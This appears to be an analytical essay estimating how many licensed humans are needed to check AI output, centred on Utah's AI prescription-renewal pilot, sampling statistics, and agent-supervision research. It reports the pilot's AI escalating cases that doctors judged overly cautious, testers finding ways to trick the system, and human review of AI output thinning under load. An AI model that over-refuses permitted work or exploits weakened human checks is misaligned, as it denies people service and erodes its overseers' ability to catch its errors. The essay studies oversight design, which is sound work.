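Checking output after release takes as many signer hours as checking it before, but nobody has to wait for the signer. It suits errors that people can undo. A doctor who spots a wrong 90-day renewal the next morning can phone the patient, but a weak beam is much harder to fix once the building is finished.

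Rules can also combine escalation with sampling. If the AI escalates a share e of cases and the signer samples a share s of the rest, then

f = e + s × (1 − e)

If 20% of the output is escalated and humans check a 10% sample of the rest, the share that humans check (f) is 28%. Some states already let doctors use sampling, co-signing only a share of the charts of the people they supervise.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

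Utah is trying to move in stages from full review to sampling, and it has published much of the paperwork. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 it signed such an agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant. The state announced the program on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene.

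A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor. It is allowed to renew only about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, and it is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

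The signed text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three stages of checking:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyze the escalated cases every quarter.

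Accounts of these stages conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that stage. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the 250 as a number of patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives it as the number of renewals in each drug class.

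The signed agreement sets the first-stage threshold in patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines leaves the first stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and metabolic. If the groups follow those classes, doctors must approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the whole list can leave the first stage.

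Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor at all three stages, including the last, when that doctor may never have seen the case. Patients can still sue, but under the agreement the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. This signer is therefore less accountable than an engineer who seals a drawing. Pharmacists also see each renewal, labeled as the AI's, and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Pharmacists may end up doing some of the checking that doctors stop doing.

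### The first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases. Doctors judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

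| Outcome | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought it should have | 19 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% is biased upward, because a second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system. That review could raise the score but not lower it, though a second doctor might have objected to some of the other 66 cases. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

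However, 91% may be close to the best possible score. According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors differ on 9% of renewals, even a perfect system would appear to be wrong 9% of the time. Disagreements also don't necessarily lead to harm. About three months in, the state reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

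These results also give a realistic f for the third stage. With 28% of cases escalated and a 10% sample of the rest, f is 0.28 + 0.10 × 0.72, or about 35%. That is more than three times the 10% sampling rate, and escalated cases probably take longer to review than routine ones. Halving the sample to 5% would lower f only to 32%, while eliminating the escalations that doctors thought overly cautious would lower it to about 27%. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can tune the system to approve more.

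### The medical board's call to halt

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical board asked for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

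The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the program already met the normal standard of care. That is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it does not justify the third, in which most patients would get a renewal that no doctor had considered.

In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) came closer to answering the board's objection, arguing that doctors often don't reassess the patient anyway. Covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue some refills without reaching the prescriber. If so, the fair comparison is between an AI that asks every patient a full set of questions and a doctor who spends seconds on a request. The office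 acknowledged that national data on how closely doctors review refills are limited, and that a patient's history over time matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

Other doctors' groups share the board's concern. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Stanford Law School had criticized the lack of any plan for independent evaluation, and the state has since started one. It also set up a joint working group with the medical board.

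About seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. Its original term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state. A blog post of 1 December still described it as running under its agreement (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*). The state has meanwhile added three pilots, reported in October, that could end with AI providing care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One company, Nolla Health, may have its AI write a patient's first prescription for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

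### What a clean sample proves

If a signer checks n randomly chosen cases of an AI's output and finds no errors, the AI's error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the AI makes errors in a share p of cases, the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)^n, and the upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3 ÷ n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

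If 250 checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. The table shows what that means for a service that handles a million cases a year.

| Checks with no errors | Error rate is probably below | Errors a year this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Each error found raises the limit. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one error and 6.3 with two, so two errors in 250 checks are compatible with a true error rate as high as 2.5%.

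The calculation also assumes that the signer recognizes every error. If signers notice only a share d of errors, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (n × d). In the mammography experiment with a simulated AI, very experienced readers gave the correct rating only 46% of the time when the AI was wrong. If doctors reviewing prescriptions did no better, 250 checks that found no errors would show only that the error rate is below 2.6%. A firm can estimate d by planting known errors among the cases.

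A second Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, has numerical pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first test and nine in the second. A system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing the first test by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second. In the second test, however, doctors review the requests only after patients have received the drugs. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with its AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Its 91% rate would fail Legion's first test, but its drug list is much broader, so doctors may find more to disagree about.

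### Why a sample hardly grows with volume

The rule of three doesn't depend on the total number of cases, so a batch of a million needs almost the same sample size as a batch of ten thousand, provided the signer picks the cases at random. The next table gives the number of clean checks needed to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cases in a batch are wrong.

| Items in the batch | Clean checks needed | Share of items checked (f) |
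|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

At three minutes a check, the batch of 1,000 takes 13 signer hours and the batch of a million takes 15. A thousandfold rise in output adds only two hours of work, so the number of signers per unit of output falls towards zero as volume grows. A stricter standard increases the sample much more, since tolerating one error in 1,000 instead of one in 100 takes ten times as many checks.

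Utah's rule instead sets a percentage. At 10%, a service with 1,000 renewals a month would check 100 of them, and finding no errors would show only that the error rate is below 3%. A service with 100,000 renewals would check 10,000, and finding no errors would show that the rate is below 0.03%. A percentage therefore gives weak evidence about small services and makes large ones check far more than they need to measure a 1% error rate. It also makes the number of signers grow in proportion to output, which a fixed requirement of 300 checks a month would not do, even though the two rules are identical for a service with 3,000 cases a month.

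### When a small sample fails

Sampling measures how common errors are, but it leaves nearly all of them in place. That may be acceptable for a misspelled address. Suppose instead that one renewal in 10,000 does a patient serious harm. Checking 250 renewals would miss the problem 98% of the time, and checking 1,250 would miss it 88% of the time. Ruling out an error rate that high would take 30,000 clean checks. A million renewals would include about 100 such cases, and a 10% sample would find about ten of them after the patients had received the drugs.

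A regulator can respond by setting a different f for each level of risk. The state's May memo does this for the more dangerous drugs on Doctronic's list. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has removed it. For blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each refill, and refer the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. Patients would also have to see a doctor at around 90 days, and a doctor would then review them twice a year. For these drugs f would be well above 10%, and an estimator would need a separate figure for each level of risk.

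Changing the model causes a different problem, because a sample describes only the version that produced it. If Doctronic escalates less, as it plans to, the system would approve borderline cases that it used to pass to doctors, and its record on easier cases would be weak evidence of how well it handles them. Adding drugs to the list has the same effect. If the count restarts with every version and each version needs 300 clean checks, a company that updates its model monthly needs 3,600 checks a year instead of 300. That is still few for a large service, but it could be most of the output of a small one.

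Early patients may also differ from later ones. The May memo acknowledges that people who choose an AI renewal service self-select in unknown ways, and a service that starts with healthy, confident users may later attract sicker ones. Ordinary samples also seldom include deliberate misuse. Outside testers who tried to trick Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, although the state judged that the system's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

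Clustered mistakes are harder to find than scattered ones. Two hundred doctors make different mistakes, but one program can make the same mistake for every patient with a particular combination of drugs. If a program always mishandles a drug that accounts for 0.2% of renewals, a random sample of 250 renewals has only a 39% chance of including even one for that drug. If the sample misses them, a service with a million renewals a year makes the same error 2,000 times a year.

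The state's switch to 250 prescriptions per medication group makes the check more informative for each group. If 250 checks were spread evenly across nine groups, each group would get about 28, and finding no errors in a group would show only that its error rate is below about 10%. With 250 checks in each group, that limit falls to 1.2%. But because the state counts prescriptions instead of patients, one person with three drugs can supply three of the 250. If an error in the system's reading of that person's medical history affects all three, the results aren't independent, and the sample provides less evidence than its size suggests.

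A record review also can't detect harm that the record doesn't show. Stanford Law School notes that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient, and may catch other illnesses at that visit. Each renewal in a sample could be correct on paper even if patients as a group were missing checkups. Detecting the resulting harm would require comparing patients' health with and without the service.

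### Laws that require a person to judge each case

This arithmetic doesn't matter where the law requires a person to judge every case, as Utah may soon do for most clinical AI. On 24 November 2026, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a state legislator posted a draft law for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, a system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review" could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. The same limit would apply to systems that carry out a clinical action under a written protocol before a clinician sees it.

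Meaningful review means that a licensed clinician evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that don't count:

- reviewing only a sample of cases
- reviewing a case once the patient already has the result
- making sure only that the software worked or that someone filled in the whole form
- releasing the output by default, with the clinician able to step in and block it
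- review by a clinician who is too busy or too poorly informed to judge each case properly

Doctronic's second and third stages would both fail this test. The draft would allow experiments with them but require f = 100% everywhere else. The last item on the list also requires some minimum t, since a hospital could not meet the rule by giving one doctor 2,000 approvals a day. The draft gives no number, so a court or regulator would have to decide how many approvals are too many.

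Lawsuits could push signers in the same direction even without such a law. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which people judged a malpractice case against a radiologist. About 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A cautious signer might read everything twice, which would raise t above what any rule requires.

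In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized an AI law firm called Garfield.Law. The firm's AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system needs the client's approval before each step and is not allowed to propose case law, where language models are prone to inventing sources. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, and the authority wanted to see that the firm had processes for checking the quality of that work.

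At Garfield the client approves every step, but clients usually can't tell whether a legal document is sound. Their approval doesn't count towards f, which measures only what the signer examines. The authority didn't state in its announcement what share of documents a solicitor must read, so an estimator would have to ask the firm how much its solicitors read.

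## Calculating the signers needed for a volume of AI output

Once an estimator chooses a review fraction, f, every term in the formula N = Q × f × t ÷ H has a value. The estimates below assume that AI produces every first draft and that the law still requires a human signature.

### A thousand audits

Suppose AI does all the staff work on 1,000 audits a year that used to take 6,500 hours each. The estimate also assumes that:

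- the lead partner still spends 293 hours on each audit and the review partner 51, the medians in the confidential American records
- those 344 hours are part of the 6,500
- a partner has 1,080 hours a year for clients, or 60% of an 1,800-hour year
- other staff spent all of their 1,800 hours a year on audits

The partners' work totals 344,000 hours and requires 319 partners. The other 6,156 hours per audit used to take 3,420 people. Employment therefore falls from about 3,740 to about 320, so the signature rule preserves roughly one job in twelve.

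The least certain assumption is that partners' hours stay the same once their teams have gone. If people still have to do the managers' share, which averaged 685 hours on the largest audits in the 1980s study, each audit takes 1,029 human hours and the thousand audits need about 950 people. If instead a third of the lead partner's 293 hours was spent directing staff who are no longer there, the audits need about 230 partners.

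### A million scans

Suppose AI drafts reports on a million CT and MRI scans of the brain and spine. A radiologist examines and signs every one, and each radiologist works 220 shifts a year.

| Scans per shift | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|
| 19 | 239 |
| 26 | 175 |
| 67 | 68 |

Ivanovic and colleagues recommended 19 to 26 scans to limit errors, so a hospital could manage with 68 radiologists if it tolerated more mistakes.

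American radiologists work fewer than 220 days a year on average. At the 156 days in Davenport's data, reading a million scans at 26 a shift would take 247 radiologists. The type of scan matters even more, since a million X-rays would take only 28 radiologists at the British planning rate of 80 per half-day session.

AI changes this estimate much less than it changes the audit estimate, because the radiologists who sign the reports also used to write them. If AI drafts save 15.5% of reporting time, as they did for X-rays at Northwestern, the number of radiologists needed falls from 175 to 148.

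### A million prescription renewals

If a doctor takes two minutes to check a renewal and has 1,500 hours a year for checking, a million renewals a year take 33,333 hours, or about 22 doctors. Checking a random 10% takes about two doctors.

The second figure leaves out the cases that the AI passes to a doctor. In Utah's pilot, the AI escalated 28% of requests. Adding a 10% sample of the rest brings f to about 35% and the number of doctors needed to about eight. Escalated cases are also likely to take longer. If each takes ten minutes (an invented figure), the service needs 33 doctors. Checking every case, with the same ten minutes for each escalated one, would take 47. Sampling then reduces the number of doctors by 30%, rather than the 90% expected from the sampling rate.

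### Ten thousand building designs

Engineering rules set no ratio of signers to output, so the estimate has to be a range. In the hypothetical office that designs small commercial buildings, the engineer spends 20 hours on each design and another 40 hours a year on each designer, who finishes eight designs a year. The engineer's total is therefore 25 hours per design, or 20 if AI replaces the designers. A designer who works 1,500 hours a year spends 187.5 hours on each design.

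| What the law requires of the engineer | Engineer's hours per design | Engineers for 10,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Review and correct a finished design | 11 | 73 |
| Hold responsible charge throughout | 20 | 133 |
| Hold responsible charge and redo the design without AI | 207.5 | 1,383 |

The professional society rejects the first reading, although a Utah statute allows something close to it for certain plans. The last reading is the strictest interpretation of North Carolina's guidelines. Before AI, the same designs took 1,250 designers and 167 engineers, or 1,417 people, at 25 engineer-hours a design. The software could therefore remove 95% of the jobs or 2%, depending on how a board interprets its rule. Better data on engineers' hours would narrow the range within each row but wouldn't show which row applies.

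### Eight agents per doctor

California lets a doctor supervise eight physician assistants at a time. If each assistant handles 4,000 visits a year, a million visits a year need at least 32 doctors. Applying the same cap to AI agents could give almost any number of signers, because an operator can divide the work among as many or as few agents as it likes.

| How the operator arranges the work | Agents | Fewest doctors under the cap |
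|---|---|---|
| One agent handles all the visits in turn, at half a minute each | 1 | 1 |
| Visits last ten minutes and are spread evenly around the clock, with one agent per patient | 19 at a time | 3 at a time |
| Every visit gets its own agent, and all of them count towards the cap | 1,000,000 | 125,000 |

Agents also create other agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) counted the helpers that coding agents started when they were free to choose how many. On a set of programming tests called ProgramBench, Anthropic's Claude Code started an average of 11 on easy tasks and 31 on hard ones. The number running at once peaked at an average of eight on easy tasks, which is California's limit for one supervisor. On hard tasks the peak was about 14, so a single task would need two supervisors. OpenAI's Codex often started fewer helpers, so the number of supervisors needed would depend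 on which product a firm used.

A legislator who wants a cap to limit workload has to write it in units the operator cannot redefine, such as patients or reports per signer.

### Which input matters most

Because the formula multiplies or divides by f, t and H, a 10% change in any of them changes the answer by about 10%, but they differ in how far they can realistically vary. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values from the first estimates. The range of one to five minutes for a renewal is invented, and the other ranges come from the data and rules for each profession.

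| Estimate | Changing the hours or shifts available (H) | Changing the time per unit (t) | Changing the review fraction (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits (319) | 265 to 344, for 1,300 to 1,000 hours | 319 to 953, without and with human managers' review | Fixed at 100% |
| Scans (175) | 175 to 247, for 220 to 156 shifts | 68 to 239, for 67 to 19 scans a shift | 175 to 350, for one or two readers |
| Renewals (22) | 22 to 33, for 1,500 to 1,000 hours | 11 to 56, for one to five minutes | 2 to 22, for 10% to 100% |

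H matters least because the number of working hours in a year is limited. If the law fixes f, most of the uncertainty comes from t. If a regulator can choose f, f matters most and can be much lower than 10%. Checking a fixed sample of 300 renewals would take a doctor only ten hours a year.

Several inputs can also be wrong at once. If radiologists read 19 scans a shift and work 156 shifts a year, and two of them read each scan, a million scans a year take 675 radiologists. At 67 scans a shift, 220 shifts a year and one reader per scan, the same volume takes 68. The estimate for scans therefore spans a tenfold range unless the estimator can rule out some of the combinations.

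### Work that does not grow with volume

Some of a signer's work is the same size however much the AI produces. For a renewal service it includes testing each new version of the model, revising the list of permitted drugs, studying past errors and answering the regulator. If F is the number of hours this takes each year, the formula becomes

N = (F + Q × f × t) ÷ H

With an invented F of 3,000 hours and the other assumptions as before, a renewal service needs the following numbers of doctors:

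| Renewals a year | Checking every one | Checking a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2 | 4.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 224.2 | 24.2 |

Fixed work takes up nearly all of the doctors' time at a small service that samples, but very little of it at a large service that checks every case. Because of fixed work, the number of doctors needed also depends on how many firms share the market. If ten companies each handle 100,000 renewals and check 10% of them, they need 22 doctors in total, the same number the first estimate gave for checking every case. If the ten merged, they would need about four.

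### How much output would have to grow

If the number of signers is proportional to output, employment stays level when output grows by a factor equal to the number of people needed for a given output before AI divided by the number needed after.

| Estimate | People before | People after | Output must grow to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 3,740 | 319 | 11.7 times |
| Building designs, under responsible charge | 1,417 | 133 | 10.6 times |
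| Renewals, 10% sample plus escalated cases | 22 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| Scans, with AI drafts | 175 | 148 | 1.2 times |

Radiology could manage this easily. Exams at the American sites in Davenport's study grew by 31% in about six years, and at that rate the extra 18% would take less than four years. Auditing almost certainly couldn't, because a company needs only one audit a year however cheap audits become. Lower prices might persuade some private firms to buy one voluntarily, but hardly enough to produce nearly twelve times as many audits. Cheaper design might lead clients to ask for more alternatives before they build, but the engineer has to seal only the one they choose.

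*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that when software cannot test whether an output is correct, human review grows in proportion to output, even if easier checking reduces the review each unit needs. This holds for audits, scans and sealed drawings until a regulator accepts a sample of fixed size. After that, growth in output does not restore the lost jobs.

Level employment also wouldn't mean that the same people kept their jobs. An audit junior can't sign an opinion, so even if audits multiplied, the new jobs would go to licensed people with years of experience.

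### How many agents one person can watch

The estimates assume that a person can work at the stated pace all year. Research on people who control several robots offers a way to test this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once:

fan-out = 1 + (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the person)

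In Olsen and Wood's model in *Fan-out*, a robot's performance declines while the operator ignores it, and it can be left alone until its performance drops below an acceptable level. They compare two extremes. A car needs its driver nearly all the time, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months.

For an AI agent, the time alone is how long it works before somebody has to check the result. If an agent works for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of checking, one person can supervise 20 agents, a fan-out of 20. Each agent finishes one task an hour, so the person approves 20 tasks an hour. If a faster model does the same work in 12 minutes and checking still takes three, fan-out drops to 5, but each agent finishes four tasks an hour, so the person still approves 20. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar effect in robots, where an operator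 can ignore a slower robot for longer.

Fan-out is therefore a poor guide to output per signer, which depends only on the three minutes of checking. A high number of agents per person may also mean that the work gets little checking. The developers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) run three to eight agents or projects in parallel, and one describes a mode in which the tool approves everything by default. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), running many agents at once is common inside OpenAI, while most outside users of Codex still do the majority of the work themselves.

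The research is more useful for what it shows about human limits. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy for more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit to an eight-hour day leaves 5.6 hours for checking:

- A doctor who works 215 days a year has about 1,200 hours instead of 1,500, so a million renewals need 28 doctors instead of 22.
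- A radiologist who reads 67 scans a shift has five minutes for each, a third of the 15 minutes that British planners allow for a CT scan of one body part.
- At 26 scans a shift the radiologist has 13 minutes, which is close to the planning figure.

The 70% figure comes from people controlling vehicles, who have to react to events. Someone reading reports at their own pace may be able to stay busy for longer. But the test still gives a reason, independent of the hospital's error records, to doubt the estimate of 68 radiologists.

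Adding agents also makes each one take longer to supervise. Olsen and Wood divide the time a person spends on a robot into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two grow with the size of the team. Suppose an agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, which gives a fan-out of 10. If each agent on the team adds 12 seconds to every interaction, the person can handle only seven. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts that performance leveled off at about eight robots per person in Olsen and Wood's experiments with simulated search robots. The 2014 paper found no such plateau in other tasks, so eight is not a general limit for robots, just as it is not one for physician assistants.

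### When several agents need attention at once

The basic formula assumes that agents need help one after another in perfect rotation. If the ten agents in the last example all stop at the same moment, the last one waits 27 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = 1 + time alone ÷ (attention time + waiting time)

An agent may wait because the person is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, point out that these two causes are hard to tell apart in practice, since the robot stands idle in both cases.

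Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting time in a simulation where each operator supervised four drones attacking air defenses. The drones flew themselves, and the operator rerouted them when something unexpected happened and gave the orders to arm and fire. Counting the time drones waited for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The prediction fell by 36% even in a highly automated version where the operator handled only exceptions. Someone predicted to handle ten agents before counting waits would handle six or seven after a 36% loss and three after a 67% loss. A firm that relies on a person to step in when an agent goes wrong should plan for these lower numbers.

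A 70% limit is sensible because waits rise steeply above it. In a simple queueing model, with requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the signer is busy. For checks that average three minutes, the average wait is seven minutes at 70% and 27 minutes at 90%, and it grows without limit as u approaches 100%.

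When two people who are each busy 70% of the time share a single queue, requests wait about three minutes on average, compared with seven if each person has a separate queue. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies queuing theory to a team of remote pilots who jointly manage a larger number of aircraft. Doctors could pool renewals in the same way because any of them can judge a case from the record, but an engineer in responsible charge can't easily hand a question to a colleague who hasn't followed the design.

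The formula gives too few signers for work that can't wait until the afternoon, as it did for anesthesiologists with several patients starting anesthesia at once. The estimates for less urgent work don't change.

### When output grows faster than the signers

So far the number of signers (N) has adjusted to the work. But licensed professionals take years to train, so in the short run N is fixed and another variable has to change.

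People may check a smaller share of the output. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for the share checked. If software can do 20% of the checking and the available people can do half of the rest, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles, the same people can do only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40%.

People may check less carefully where rules or customs fix the number of checks. Gan found that at ICLR, a machine-learning conference with volunteer reviewers, reviews have kept pace with submissions at about four per paper since 2021, but since 2022 they have become shorter and the reviewers less confident. That fits a falling t with an unchanged f, although shorter reviews are not necessarily worse. Spatola (2026) makes a similar argument about government offices in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*,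 saying that time pressure and productivity targets can lead reviewers to merely ratify decisions.

Regulators could instead limit the output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When work exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The operator would also plant errors in the queue and track how many the reviewers catch. Under such a rule, the number of signers determines the output: Q = N × H ÷ (f × t). With ten doctors checking every renewal for two minutes, the service could issue 450,000 a year.

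In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) argues that AI will have to do less autonomous work in high-stakes fields as it becomes more capable, because people remain liable, can check only so much, and get worse at noticing errors in fluent AI text the more of it they read. Naito therefore recommends hard limits on daily caseloads and a ban on approving cases in batches. The argument applies just to fields where human judgment is the only way to tell whether an output is right. Naito also assumes that better models don't help, which is doubtful because a model that makes a tenth as many errors does less harm even if the reviewer catches none of them.

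### Economists who expect checking to sustain paid work

Catalini and colleagues make the fullest case that human checking will limit what AI can produce. They argue that judging quality is a different problem from verifying it at scale, since someone who can recognize good work from one agent doesn't have enough hours to check the work of a hundred. Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks that all have to get done. Catalini and colleagues borrow from this model to argue that even if AI automates 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of human oversight holds back growth.

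Their cost of checking also covers more than t. It is the verifier's pay multiplied by the time mistakes take to show, divided by the verifier's experience. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but an engineer may remain liable for a building for decades, which adds to the price of a signature even if the check takes an hour. A firm pays for checking only if this cost is below what the task is worth to it. If a doctor's two-minute check costs $5 and a renewal earns the company $4, the company would release renewals unchecked unless a rule required the check. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that paying for oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work without supervision.

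Gan assumes that some checking stays human because of liability, certification and ownership of the judgment. In one example, 60% of an occupation's tasks are producing work and 40% are evaluating it, and half of the evaluation must stay human. If AI took over all of the production, a quarter of the original labor would remain. The audit estimate gives about the same share if managers' review remains, and a third of that if only partners remain. But Gan chose the one-half figure for illustration, and the paper's employment data do not show that AI has yet shifted work from producing to evaluating. Employment has grown more slowly in production-heavy white-collar occupations since 2012, and that trend did not change after 2022.

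Neither paper says that checking would employ many people. Catalini and colleagues expect high rewards for those who can verify work and take on liability, but there could be few such people. They also think the arrangement is unstable, because junior staff learn to check by doing the work that AI takes over, and senior staff who record their expertise help to train their replacements.

Solving the first problem would raise employment in the audit estimate by about a third, from 319 to about 420. If 3.3% of the 319 partners leave each year, a rate Gan uses in an illustration, the firms need 10 or 11 replacements annually. If training one takes ten years, they must employ about 105 trainees whose work AI could do more cheaply. Each firm would prefer its competitors to pay for that training.

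### Economists who expect little

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with enough computing power to perform any task a person can. Machines take over the work that growth depends on, because people's limited hours would hold the economy back if they kept a share of that work. People may keep work that the economy can grow without expanding, such as crafts, hospitality or judging court cases. Average pay ends up higher than before AI, but nobody earns more than it would cost a computer to do the same job, so labor's share of national income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, expects most human work to survive because it isn't worth automating, according to Fortune's (2026) summary.

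In the model, more computing power can make up for a lack of human touch. That assumption fails where the law accepts only a human signature, because no amount of computing can produce one. If the economy couldn't grow without signed output, signers would become ever more expensive, and the pressure to repeal the rule would grow with their pay. If the economy could grow without it, signing would resemble the judicial work on Restrepo's list, and it could employ people indefinitely without earning them much of the total income. Catalini and colleagues reply that humans "will indeed be missed", because unverified machine output can consume resources without producing anything of value.

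Another argument for doing little checking is that it stops being worthwhile as AI improves. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional who can pay to double-check an AI's advice. The AI is either reliable or guessing, and a check catches a guess only some of the time. Suppose that a check costs $10, catches half the guesses, and saves an average of $1,000 per guess caught (invented figures). If the AI guesses in 10% of cases, the average check saves $50. At 1%, it saves $5, which is less than it costs. The paper concludes that once the technology is accurate enough, the law can dispense with supervision and make the developer liable, which gives the developer a reason to improve the system further.

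They also find that a better AI can lead professionals to stop checking while checks are still worth making. The model does not specify how accurate the AI must be before checks stop being worthwhile, and for work like structural engineering, where a single failure can kill people, that threshold would be very high. If each caught error saved $1 million, checks in the example would pay for themselves until the AI guessed in only one case in 50,000.

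Software may also become better than people at checking. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that the need for company boards will erode once humans can no longer compete at monitoring. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker trained on similar data tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Blycha and colleagues add that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem doesn't by itself prevent it. These objections weaken as checkers become more independent of what they check, and they don't apply where a computer can prove that an output is correct, as it now can for much of mathematics.

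If a state accepted De Chiara and colleagues' conclusion for prescription renewals, f would fall to zero. A service with a million renewals a year would still have its 3,000 hours of fixed work, enough to occupy two doctors.
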